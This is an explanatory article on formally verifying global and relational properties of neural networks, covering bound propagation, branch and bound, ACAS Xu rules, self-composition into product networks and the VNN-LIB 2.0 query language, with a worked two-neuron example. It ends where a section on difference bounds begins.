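# Verifying global and relational properties of neural networks

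## Networks, verifiers and the kinds of property

Neural network verification uses a computer program, called a verifier, to try to prove that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and returns a proof, a counterexample (an input on which the property fails) or no answer.

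Most of these proofs concern small changes to one known input, for example that a network still classifies a photograph of a stop sign correctly after slight noise is added. Many requirements do not fit that form. A collision-avoidance network for aircraft should never report "clear of conflict" while an intruder is close and straight ahead, whatever the exact speeds. This is a global property because it must hold over a large region of inputs. A credit model should not change its decision when only the applicant's sex changes, and a compressed copy of a network should agree with the original. These are relational properties because they compare multiple runs.

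### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The networks here mostly use ReLU, the function max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU network is linear over any region where no neuron's input changes sign. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, and most verification methods depend on that.

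The worked example has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each between 0 and 1.

On this unit square x1 + x2 is never negative, so the first neuron always passes its input on. The second neuron does so only when x1 is at least x2. The output is then (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, and otherwise it is x1 + x2, so f(x1, x2) = max(x1 + x2, 2·x1). The output ranges from 0 to 2, and it equals 2 along the whole edge where x1 = 1. When an example needs a decision, an output of 1 or more counts as "yes".

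### Proving a limit on the output

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 2. A verifier has only the weights, not the simplified formula with the maximum in it. The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation with intervals. From the limits on the inputs, x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2] and x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, the two values lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the output lies in [0, 3]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first neuron reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second reaches 1 only at (1, 0), but interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as if one input could produce both.

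Tracking how the neurons depend on the inputs gives a tighter bound. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Replacing the second neuron with this linear bound shows that the output is at most x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. Zonotopes, sets described by a centre plus a sum of directions each scaled by a number between −1 and 1, also track this dependence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses this network as its running example and obtains [0, 3] with a zonotope, because it gives the second neuron an error term twice as wide as necessary. The narrowest error term gives [0, 2.5].

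The remaining gap comes entirely from the second neuron. This neuron is unstable, meaning its input can be positive or negative within the region, so the verifier must approximate it or treat the two signs separately. Treating them separately completes the proof. If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the output is 2·x1, which is at most 2. If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, the second neuron contributes 0 and the output is x1 + x2, which is also at most 2. The verifier must add the linear expressions before bounding them, because bounding each one separately with intervals would still give an upper bound of 3 in the positive case.

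This is a small example of branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the general procedure, which is to compute bounds, discard every case whose bounds exclude a counterexample, split the others and repeat. A verifier can split on the sign of a neuron, as above, or cut the input region into smaller boxes. The choice matters even in this example, because the straight-line bound gives a limit of 2 + h/2 on a box of side h in the corner at (1, 1), so cutting up the square can prove any limit above 2 but never 2 itself.

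All the bounds above come from sound methods, whose proofs are always correct. But a sound method can fail to prove a true property. A verifier that stopped at a bound of 2.5 could not confirm the limit of 2. If it reported a violation, that would be a false alarm, which anyone can expose by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds a proof or a real counterexample.

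There are two standard ways to hand the exact problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) adds one variable d, restricted to 0 or 1, for each unstable neuron. For the second neuron, with value a, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x1 − x2, a ≤ d, a ≤ x1 − x2 + (1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces a = x1 − x2, and setting d = 0 forces a = 0, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. Maximising x1 + x2 + a then gives 2. The alternative is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Here the conditions describe a counterexample, an input in the square with output above 2. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases, and a naive solver may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons.

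In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reduced that work by postponing the splits. Their solver lets a ReLU condition be violated temporarily, repairs it, and splits only on neurons that keep needing repair. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, it often had to split on only about a tenth of them. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case.

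The strongest approach in 2026 is branch and bound with fast bound propagation, run on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which works this way, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It also reports that eight of the thirteen tools gave wrong answers or claimed violations without a valid counterexample, including one such error by the winner. Even a sound method can give wrong results if its implementation has bugs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) also points out that verifiers often treat the network as computing with real numbers, while the deployed network uses rounded floating-point arithmetic.

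### Local robustness and what it leaves unproved

Most verifiers were built to check local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input c, with radius ε, if it assigns every input within distance ε of c the same class as c. Distance usually means the largest change in any single coordinate of the input, so the neighbourhood is a box.

In the example, take c = (0.8, 0.2) and ε = 0.1. The output at c is 1.6, a "yes". x1 is at least 0.7 everywhere in the box, so the output is at least 1.4 and the answer stays "yes". The proof is easy because x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.8 within this box, so the second neuron is stable and there is nothing to split. The same neuron is unstable over the whole square.

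The proof does not cover the other 96% of the square. With ten inputs instead of two, a box of the same width covers only about one ten-millionth of the region. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, mainly object that local specifications cover the input space only sparsely, and that a network in use will very probably receive inputs far from any known one. A result at one point also does not necessarily carry over to others. Katz and colleagues tested five points on a single aircraft network with radius 0.05, and they proved robustness at three and found counterexamples at the other two.

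A failed local proof can also be hard to interpret. The input (0.52, 0.3) gets a narrow "yes" (1.04) and (0.45, 0.3) gets a "no" (0.9). Any network that gives both answers has a boundary between them, and inputs close enough to that boundary will fail the test however sensible the network is. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) list this as a limitation of local robustness, along with the fact that it doesn't cover other inputs.

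A property can go beyond local robustness in two independent ways. It can cover a larger input region while still constraining each run separately, as the limit of 2 on the whole unit square did. It can also compare several runs, even in a small region, for instance by requiring a compressed network to agree with the original near one particular image. Global robustness does both. Each extension makes verification harder, because a larger region makes more neurons unstable and a second run doubles the number of neurons the verifier has to handle.

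### Properties of several runs

The vocabulary for comparing runs comes from computer security. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) consider policies such as noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with secret clearance have no effect on what other users see. Inspecting runs one at a time can't show whether a system meets such a policy, because whether a run is acceptable depends on the system's other runs. They define an ordinary property as a set of permitted runs, which a system satisfies if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of them. For a network without randomness, the input determines the entire run, so a statement about all pairs of runs is a statement about all pairs of inputs.

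Some hyperproperties are easier to handle than others. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation can be shown with at most k runs. When k = 1, this is ordinary safety. Local robustness is an example, because the class at c is known beforehand and a single run in the neighbourhood that gives a different class refutes the property. When k = 2, it is 2-safety, a term they adopt from Terauchi and Aiken. The claim that raising x2 never lowers the output of the example network is a 2-safety property. The run f(0.5, 0.2) = 1 alone can neither support nor refute it. A refutation needs a second run with the same x1, a larger x2 and a smaller output. No such pair exists, because the output is either 2·x1, which doesn't depend on x2, or x1 + x2, which grows with it. This holds even though the second neuron's own output falls as x2 rises.

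Clarkson and Schneider also proved that every k-safety property of a system is an ordinary safety property of k copies of it running side by side. For neural networks, the copies form a product network, which lets verifiers built for single runs check properties of pairs of runs.

The table lists the main properties. D is the input region, C a chosen part of it, P a condition on the output, and g a second network. For fairness, s is the protected attribute, an input such as sex or race that should not influence the decision, and n is the other inputs.

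| Property | Formula | Runs | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at c | for all x in D: ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class f(x) = class f(c) | 1 | 1 |
| Whole-region rule | for all x in C: P(f(x)) | 1 | 1 |
| Global robustness | for all x, x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ | 2 | 1 |
| Individual fairness | for all (s, n), (s′, n′) in D: s ≠ s′ and ‖n − n′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class f(s, n) = class f(s′, n′) | 2 | 1 |
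| Monotonicity in input i | for all x, x′ in D: xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs equal ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′) | 2 | 1 |
| Equivalence | for all x in D: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ | 2, one of each network | 2 |

Several properties in the table can be defined differently. Global robustness can require equal classes instead of nearly equal scores, but then nearby inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary violate it. For monotonicity, Boetius and Leue write a condition on input i alone and leave the other inputs free. Taken literally, that would mean the output could depend only on input i, so the table holds the other inputs equal. Equivalence is listed as a 2-safety property because *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally (2022)* treats the input-output equivalence of two ordinary programs as one.

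Until 2026, the standard language for posing problems to verifiers could not state most of the relational properties directly. Its first version assumed one network with one input and one output, so users merged several networks into one file beforehand. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged file, and that merging prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between copies of the same network. Their second version of the language allows several networks and several runs in one query. The 2026 competition included two sets of 50 problems available only in the new format, one on monotonicity and one on pairs of matching aircraft networks. There is also little research on methods. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe relational verification as much underexplored compared with local robustness.

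Group fairness is missing from the table because it concerns probabilities. A typical version requires the rate of "yes" decisions to be nearly the same in two groups: |P(yes | s = a) − P(yes | s = b)| ≤ δ. Let x2 in the example be a protected attribute that is either 0 or 1, and let x1 be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The group with x2 = 0 gets a "yes" half the time, when x1 ≥ 0.5, and the group with x2 = 1 always gets one, so the gap is 0.5. If every applicant has x1 above 0.5, the gap is zero for the same network. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar property, a limit on a system's mean response time over all its runs. No finite collection of slow runs refutes it, because enough fast ones could still bring the mean down. Similarly, no pair of applicants can refute a claim about group rates, and proving such a claim requires a description of the population as well as the network.

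## Rules that must hold over a whole input region

A rule for a whole region has the form "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B". A counterexample is a single input that satisfies A but whose output violates B, so verifiers built for local robustness can also check these rules. The rules differ from local robustness in the size of the region and in the work needed to write A and B.

### The ACAS Xu rules

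The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the lowest score determines the advice. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

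Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten rules and checked them with Reluplex. Three of the rules cover regions of very different sizes:

- φ3: the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and both are fast. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.
- φ1: the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the aircraft. The score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500.
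- φ7: the vertical separation is large. Neither strong turn may have the lowest score, at any distance up to 60,760 feet, any angle and any speed in the system's range.

| Rule | Volume of region, as a share of φ7's | Result in 2017 | Mean time per proof | Mean splits per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ3 | 1/40,000,000 | proved on all 42 networks tested | 11 minutes | 1,240 |
| φ1 | 1/5,000 | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 2.7 hours | 37,000 |
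| φ7 | 1 | timed out on the one network tested | – | – |

These times were good for 2017. Of eight simpler questions about two of the networks, the best general-purpose SMT solvers answered two within four hours. The optimiser Gurobi answered three and ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

Two of the ten rules failed, for different reasons. φ8 requires "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, a real defect that the developers planned to fix by retraining. φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 of 36 networks. That behaviour turned out to be acceptable because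 the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the error was in the rule.

Current tools settle the same problems in seconds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 186 ACAS Xu problems, which cover φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and the other six rules on one network each. Tools had 116 seconds per problem. Three of them settled every problem, proving that the rule held in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. α,β-CROWN typically took about eight seconds per problem, including about six seconds to start up. Graphics processors can't account for all of the speedup, since nnenum, one of the three tools, ran without one.

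The published results don't label the problems by rule, but judging by their order, φ7 is false and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in under seven seconds. φ3 also appears to fail on the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those networks apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. "Clear of conflict" may well be the right advice in those cases, so a correct statement of the rule leaves them out.

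Even a full set of proofs would cover only one advisory at a time. Katz and colleagues did not establish whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids collisions, which also depends on how both aircraft move.

### Why large regions take longer

The three rules differ in more than size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. The local robustness tests by Katz and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they vary the radius while keeping the network and the centre point fixed. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1, so increasing the radius tenfold made the proof take about 2,400 times as long.

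The cause is the unstable neurons. If a neuron's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the tightest straight-line upper bound is

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The bound is loosest at z = 0, where it exceeds the true value by −l·u/(u − l). For a range from −w to w, the excess is w/2, so a region twice as wide gives twice the error. This error widens the limits in the next layer, where more neurons become unstable and add more error. The verifier then has to split more often, and each level of splitting can double the number of cases.

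Loose initial bounds can also slow down the whole search. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, explain that verifiers usually compute the bounds on hidden neurons once, over the full region, and keep them while splitting the problem into cases. Recomputing them for every case takes too long, at 10 seconds per case on one network with three intermediate layers. Their method, now part of α,β-CROWN, uses existing bounds to cut away parts of the region that cannot contain a counterexample. It then updates the hidden bounds over the smaller box, which took 0.3 seconds on the same network.

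Suppose the rule is that the example network's output never exceeds 2.2 on the unit square. The linear bound from the previous section, 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, reaches 2.5, so it doesn't prove the rule. But a counterexample would have to make this expression larger than 2.2. Since x1 and x2 are at most 1, that requires x1 > 0.8 and x2 > 0.4, and the verifier can discard everything outside that corner. Inside it, x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so the second neuron is at most 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.15. The output is then at most 1.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.15, which never exceeds 2.15. This proves the rule without any splits. On some benchmark problems the method removed 96% of the cases.

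### Five inputs and three thousand

Splitting the input region, rather than the neurons, works well for ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs. Halving each input's range gives 32 boxes, and halving each range again gives 1,024. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range just once would give about 10⁹²⁵ boxes.

Splitting only a few pixels doesn't help much either. If a neuron weights n inputs equally, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 10% with five inputs and 0.016% with 3,072. Verifiers for image networks therefore mostly split neurons, since splitting a neuron removes its approximation error completely. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

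The competition results are consistent with this. The Cersyve benchmark tests whether a learned safety certificate for a controller is valid in every state of the system, not only near sample points. The systems have two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems. On CIFAR-100 it settled 64.5% of the problems, although each covered only a small neighbourhood of one image. The number of inputs is only part of the explanation, because the CIFAR-100 networks are also far larger and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, had removed the easiest cases.

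### Stating a rule for images and text

Every combination of distance, angles and speeds in an ACAS Xu box describes a possible encounter, but most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Nobody has a formula that separates pictures of an 8 from all other images, so the rule "every picture of an 8 gets the label 8" has no usable condition A. One way around this is to infer rules from the trained network itself. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) propose another way, using a generative model to define the set of pictures.

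A generative model G for the digit 8 is a network that turns a list of random numbers, the noise, into a picture of an 8. Connecting its output to the input of a classifier C gives a single larger network that maps noise to a label. Fijalkow and Gupta call C (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class c with its generator G_c,

P( for all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: C(G_c(x′)) = c ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where x is random noise from a normal distribution. To check this, they would draw noise samples, try to prove local robustness of the combined network around each one, and count the successes. About 10,000 samples give a precision of one percentage point. The outcome is a statistical estimate built from many local proofs, so it cannot exclude rare failures.

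They did not carry out the full check, because each local proof took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. At one minute each, 10,000 proofs take a week. Instead, they measured how often classifiers label generated digits correctly, without checking the neighbourhoods around those digits. Three classifiers with ordinary training scored about 99.8% on the usual test images and about 99% on generated ones. The same classifiers scored about 93% on digits from a second generator, which was also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

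Any such result depends on the generator in several ways:

- If the generator never produces a certain style of 8, the result doesn't cover that style.
- If it produces unreadable pictures, the classifier gets blamed for them. Five people looked at 100 generated digits, and four of the pictures were unreadable or misidentified.
- The distance ε applies to the noise, so it limits changes to the picture only if similar noise gives similar pictures. Fijalkow and Gupta saw this in a random walk through the noise but did not prove it.

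They also trained two generators on separate halves of a larger data set and got nearly the same scores from both. This suggests that the sample of training pictures matters little. The drop of about six points with the second generator shows that the kind of pictures matters more.

A generator also reduces the number of inputs, which makes input splitting practical again. One benchmark in the 2025 competition combines an image generator with a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. Six of the seven tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

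For text, the competition's safeNLP benchmark starts from example sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Its creators generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around each group. A small classifier must give every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 433 and refuting 647. But the point that serves as a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

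### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every operation, and rounding can make a network break a rule it would otherwise satisfy. In the example network, raising x2 never lowers the output in exact arithmetic. Suppose a computer rounds every result to two significant digits. For x1 = 0.93 and x2 = 0.05, the neurons give 0.98 and 0.88, and their sum, 1.86, rounds to 1.9. When x2 rises to 0.11, the first neuron's value of 1.04 rounds to 1.0, the second neuron gives 0.82, and their sum, 1.82, rounds to 1.8, so the output falls.

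Real hardware keeps more digits, but rounding can still make an increasing function decrease. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which always increases with x in exact arithmetic. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Rounding errors also depend on the order of additions, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines. According to Manino and colleagues, the differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs from existing verifiers.

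Rounding can also introduce errors into the verifier's own calculations. Reluplex is sound in theory, but its implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT is designed to keep its bounds valid despite rounding.

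In 2025 the competition organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the main track twice, once accepting only exact violations and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance admitted more counterexamples, which contradicted more claimed proofs and raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495. SobolBox, which samples inputs and can report a property as proved without a sound argument, accounted for 437 of the 495. The tolerance also moved NNV from first place to last on CIFAR-100, because 19 of its claimed proofs now counted as wrong.

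A more direct approach is to verify the code that computes the network, with its actual arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one network layer at a time. Supplying code for mathematical functions such as tanh, whose missing definitions could have caused some of the difficulty, brought little improvement.

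## Turning a property of several runs into a property of one network

A product network places copies of a network side by side so that an ordinary verifier can check a property of two runs. Building one is called self-composition, a method from program verification. Athavale and colleagues explain that researchers in that field compose a program with itself to prove security properties such as limits on information flow.

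### Building the product network

Suppose the question is whether two inputs to the example network that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate can give outputs more than 0.2 apart. There are four steps:

1. Copy the network. The copy has the same weights but its own inputs, x1′ and x2′.
2. Join the inputs into one list, (x1, x2, x1′, x2′). A pair of points in the unit square is now a single point in a four-dimensional box.
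3. Constrain the joint input: |x1 − x1′| ≤ 0.1 and |x2 − x2′| ≤ 0.1.
4. Subtract one output from the other, and ask an ordinary verifier whether the result can exceed 0.2.

The product network is

F = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1′ + x2′) − ReLU(x1′ − x2′).

This is a normal ReLU network with four inputs, four neurons and one output. Only the upper limit needs checking, because swapping the two inputs reverses the sign of F. Two neurons are unstable, one in each copy, so splitting on their signs gives four cases:

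| x1 − x2 | x1′ − x2′ | F | Why F is at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·(x1 − x1′) | x1 − x1′ ≤ 0.1 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | (x1 − x1′) + (x2 − x2′) | each difference is at most 0.1 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | 2·x1 − x1′ − x2′ | x2′ ≥ x1′, so F ≤ 2·(x1 − x1′) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 − 2·x1′ | x1′ ≥ x2′, so F ≤ (x1 − x1′) + (x2 − x2′) |

This proves the property. The last two rows work only if the verifier keeps the sign conditions as constraints. Without them, the expression in the third row can reach 1.1.

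With a limit of 0.19 instead of 0.2, the property is false. The verifier can return the point (1, 0, 0.9, 0), which stands for the inputs (1, 0) and (0.9, 0). Running the original network on each input confirms that the outputs are 2 and 1.8.

### Putting the rule into the network

The third step can cause trouble because the simplest kind of verifier accepts only a box, with separate limits for each input, while the condition |x1 − x1′| ≤ 0.1 links two inputs. Boetius and Leue get around this by adding two auxiliary networks. The first, here called In, turns each point of a box into a permitted tuple of inputs. The second, Sat, takes the inputs and outputs of all the copies and returns a number that is at least zero exactly when they obey the rule. The user constructs both networks by hand, rather than training them, so that they express the rule exactly.

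In the example, the box contains x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two shifts t1 and t2, each between −0.1 and 0.1. In passes on (x1, x2) as the first input and (x1 + t1, x2 + t2) as the second. The shifted point could fall outside the unit square, so In clips each coordinate z to between 0 and 1 by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)). Sat returns 0.2 − |f(x) − f(x′)|, where |d| is computed as ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d). The combined network has four inputs and ten ReLUs. At x = (1, 0) and t = (−0.1, 0), its output is exactly 0, so the pair satisfies the property with no margin. If the limit is 0.19 instead of 0.2, the output is −0.01 and the pair is a counterexample.

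In general, for a property of v runs, the combined network is

F(w) = Sat(x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾, f(x⁽¹⁾), …, f(x⁽ᵛ⁾)), where (x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾) = In(w).

Boetius and Leue's theorem states that f has the property if and only if F(w) ≥ 0 for every w in the box. The proof only substitutes the definitions. The useful part is that so many rules fit this form:

- For monotonicity, In takes two values for the chosen input and puts them in order, using a minimum and a maximum. Sat subtracts one output from the other.
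- For a Lipschitz constant K, Sat returns K·‖x − x′‖ − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖. This is why Sat needs the inputs as well as the outputs.
- For fairness, In makes one copy of the applicant for each value of the protected attribute and writes a different value into each. Sat checks that some class has the highest score in all of them.

Sat can also handle rules with "and" and "or", because a minimum is non-negative when all its terms are, and a maximum is non-negative when at least one of its terms is. In the example, the rule "both answers are yes or both are no" becomes max(min(f(x) − 1, f(x′) − 1), min(1 − f(x), 1 − f(x′))) ≥ 0. But this expression counts an output of exactly 1 as both "yes" and "no". Outputs of 1 and 0.9 therefore give a value of 0 and pass, even though the answers are "yes" and "no". Boetius and Leue note the same effect when two classes share the highest score.

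The reduction also covers only rules about all tuples of a fixed number of runs, so it can't express "for every input there is another such that …" or a claim about group rates. The verifier must accept networks whose layers branch and rejoin, since In feeds several copies and also passes the inputs directly to Sat. In 2023 Boetius and Leue knew of one leading verifier that could do this, α,β-CROWN. They ran no experiments and expected specialised methods to remain necessary. Others have used self-composition for particular properties, such as fairness (CertiFair) and properties that take a network's confidence into account (Athavale and colleagues).

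### What the second copy costs

Two copies of a network have twice as many neurons as one, and more runs need more copies. Checking a protected attribute with five values requires either one query with five copies or ten queries with two copies each, one for every pair of values. The number of inputs can double too. Halving every input range of an aircraft network gives 32 boxes for one run and 1,024 for two independent runs.

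Using two copies can square the number of cases, because any combination of signs in one copy may occur with any combination in the other. In the example, the number rose from two to four. With n unstable neurons per copy, the worst case rises from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ. Requiring the inputs to be close rules out many of these combinations. In the example, the two unstable neurons can have opposite signs only if both points lie near the diagonal, with x1 and x2 at most 0.2 apart.

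Boetius and Leue report that researchers in 2017 found global robustness infeasible to verify with the tools of the time, but that specialised methods have since succeeded. One possible reason they give is that trained networks use far fewer combinations of signs than they could.

The most serious drawback is lost correlation. The two copies are connected only at the joint input and the final subtraction, so a verifier that bounds each copy separately ignores how close their inputs are. Interval bounds put each output in [0, 3] and allow a difference of 3, although the true maximum is 0.2. Better bounds on the single network barely help, since even its exact range, [0, 2], allows a difference of 2.

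Cutting the square into smaller boxes tightens the bound only slowly. Suppose a verifier knows the exact range of f on any box. If x lies in a small square of side h, then x′ lies in the same square widened by 0.1 on every side, and the separate ranges allow a difference of up to 0.2 + 2h. To prove a limit of 0.21, h must be at most 0.005, which requires a grid of 40,000 squares. The verifier cannot prove a limit of 0.2 with any grid, although it needed only four cases when it subtracted the expressions before bounding them.

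Linear bounds on the joint network preserve part of the connection between the two copies. Using (z + 1)/2 as the upper bound for the unstable neuron in the first copy and z′/2 as the lower bound in the second gives a limit of 0.7 without any splitting. Methods that bound the difference between matching neurons directly can preserve more of the connection, but they can be used only if we know which neurons match.

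### Several networks in one query

Users of the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard query language, had to build the product network themselves. Benchmark authors also moved parts of the property into the network. For example, Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that compares an aircraft controller with a linear approximation of it. The property depends on both inputs and outputs, which the language did not support, so the benchmark authors built something close to Sat by hand, adding a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer and then a linear layer that computes the comparison.

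Because the merged file isn't the deployed one, the proof also depends on the merging script being correct. If the script builds the permitted distance into the network, changing that distance requires a new file.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the second version, which makes merging unnecessary. The query for the example would contain:

1. a network f with a two-part input x and an output y, all real numbers
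2. a second network, marked "equal-to f", with input x′ and output y′
3. the conditions that every input value lies between 0 and 1, and that x and x′ differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate
4. the condition that y − y′ is greater than 0.2.

The conditions describe a counterexample. If the verifier finds them unsatisfiable, it has proved the property. Changing 0.2 to 0.19 makes them satisfiable.

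"Equal-to" means both declarations refer to the same model file. "Isomorphic-to" means the two networks have the same structure but may have different weights, as with a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect both to improve efficiency drastically by letting verifiers transfer bounds between networks, but they give no measurements.

A query can also refer to values in hidden layers. For instance, it could test whether two nearby network inputs can give the second neuron inputs of opposite sign. Such a query uses the hidden layer's name in the model file, so it can break if someone re-exports the model with new internal names. Queries about only the network's inputs and outputs still work, because the language matches those by their order.

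Each input and output now has an explicit number type, such as 32-bit floating point. If the type is "real", the verifier may assume exact arithmetic, and the user accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed network. In the example, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0) are no longer a permitted pair with 32-bit numbers, because the closest one to 0.9 is about 0.89999998, slightly more than 0.1 away from 1. Using the next 32-bit number up instead still gives a counterexample to the limit of 0.19.

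Types also restrict comparisons. Isomorphic networks may use different number types, but the language doesn't convert between them, so a query can't subtract a 16-bit output from a 32-bit one. A user can compare two such networks by declaring everything as real, but this ignores rounding.

### Which tools support it

A tool that accepts the new format may still be unable to compare runs. Roy and colleagues deliberately let verifiers adopt the format while rejecting queries with several networks, so that developers could switch without adding every feature at once. A conforming tool reports its capabilities through a standard command. The VNN-LIB project's Solver Database records these reports and lets users search for a verifier that fits their problem.

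In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both the old and new formats, and tools used the old one when the new one contained a construct they didn't recognise. The two relational sets were among the six benchmarks in the extended track. Each tool had about 100 seconds per problem.

In that track, the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportional share. The overall scores therefore reveal something about the relational sets:

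- α,β-CROWN scored 600, the maximum, so no tool did better on either set.
- Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, scored 574. It must have earned at least 74 points on each set.
- PyRAT scored 478, including at least 78 points from the two sets together. Its team extended it to queries with several networks, using zonotopes that track relations between them.
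- CORA scored 158. Its team lists only the two relational sets from this track, where the maximum was 200.

NNV and its successor n2v also scored in the extended track, but we can't tell from their totals whether any points came from relational problems. The scores are relative, so we also can't tell from them how many of the 100 relational problems any tool solved.

Some tools still build one large network internally. Agate, an early prototype that was not entered in the relational sets, combines the model and the query into a single model that encodes whether a counterexample exists. The new language moves this work from the user to the verifier, which can either merge the copies or use information about how they match.

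## Bounding the difference between two runs

A verifier can relate two runs of a network by computing a difference bound for each neuron, which is a limit on how much the neuron's value can differ between the runs. The verifier starts from the permitted difference between the inputs and works through the network layer by layer, as in ordinary bound propagation.

### The rules for one layer

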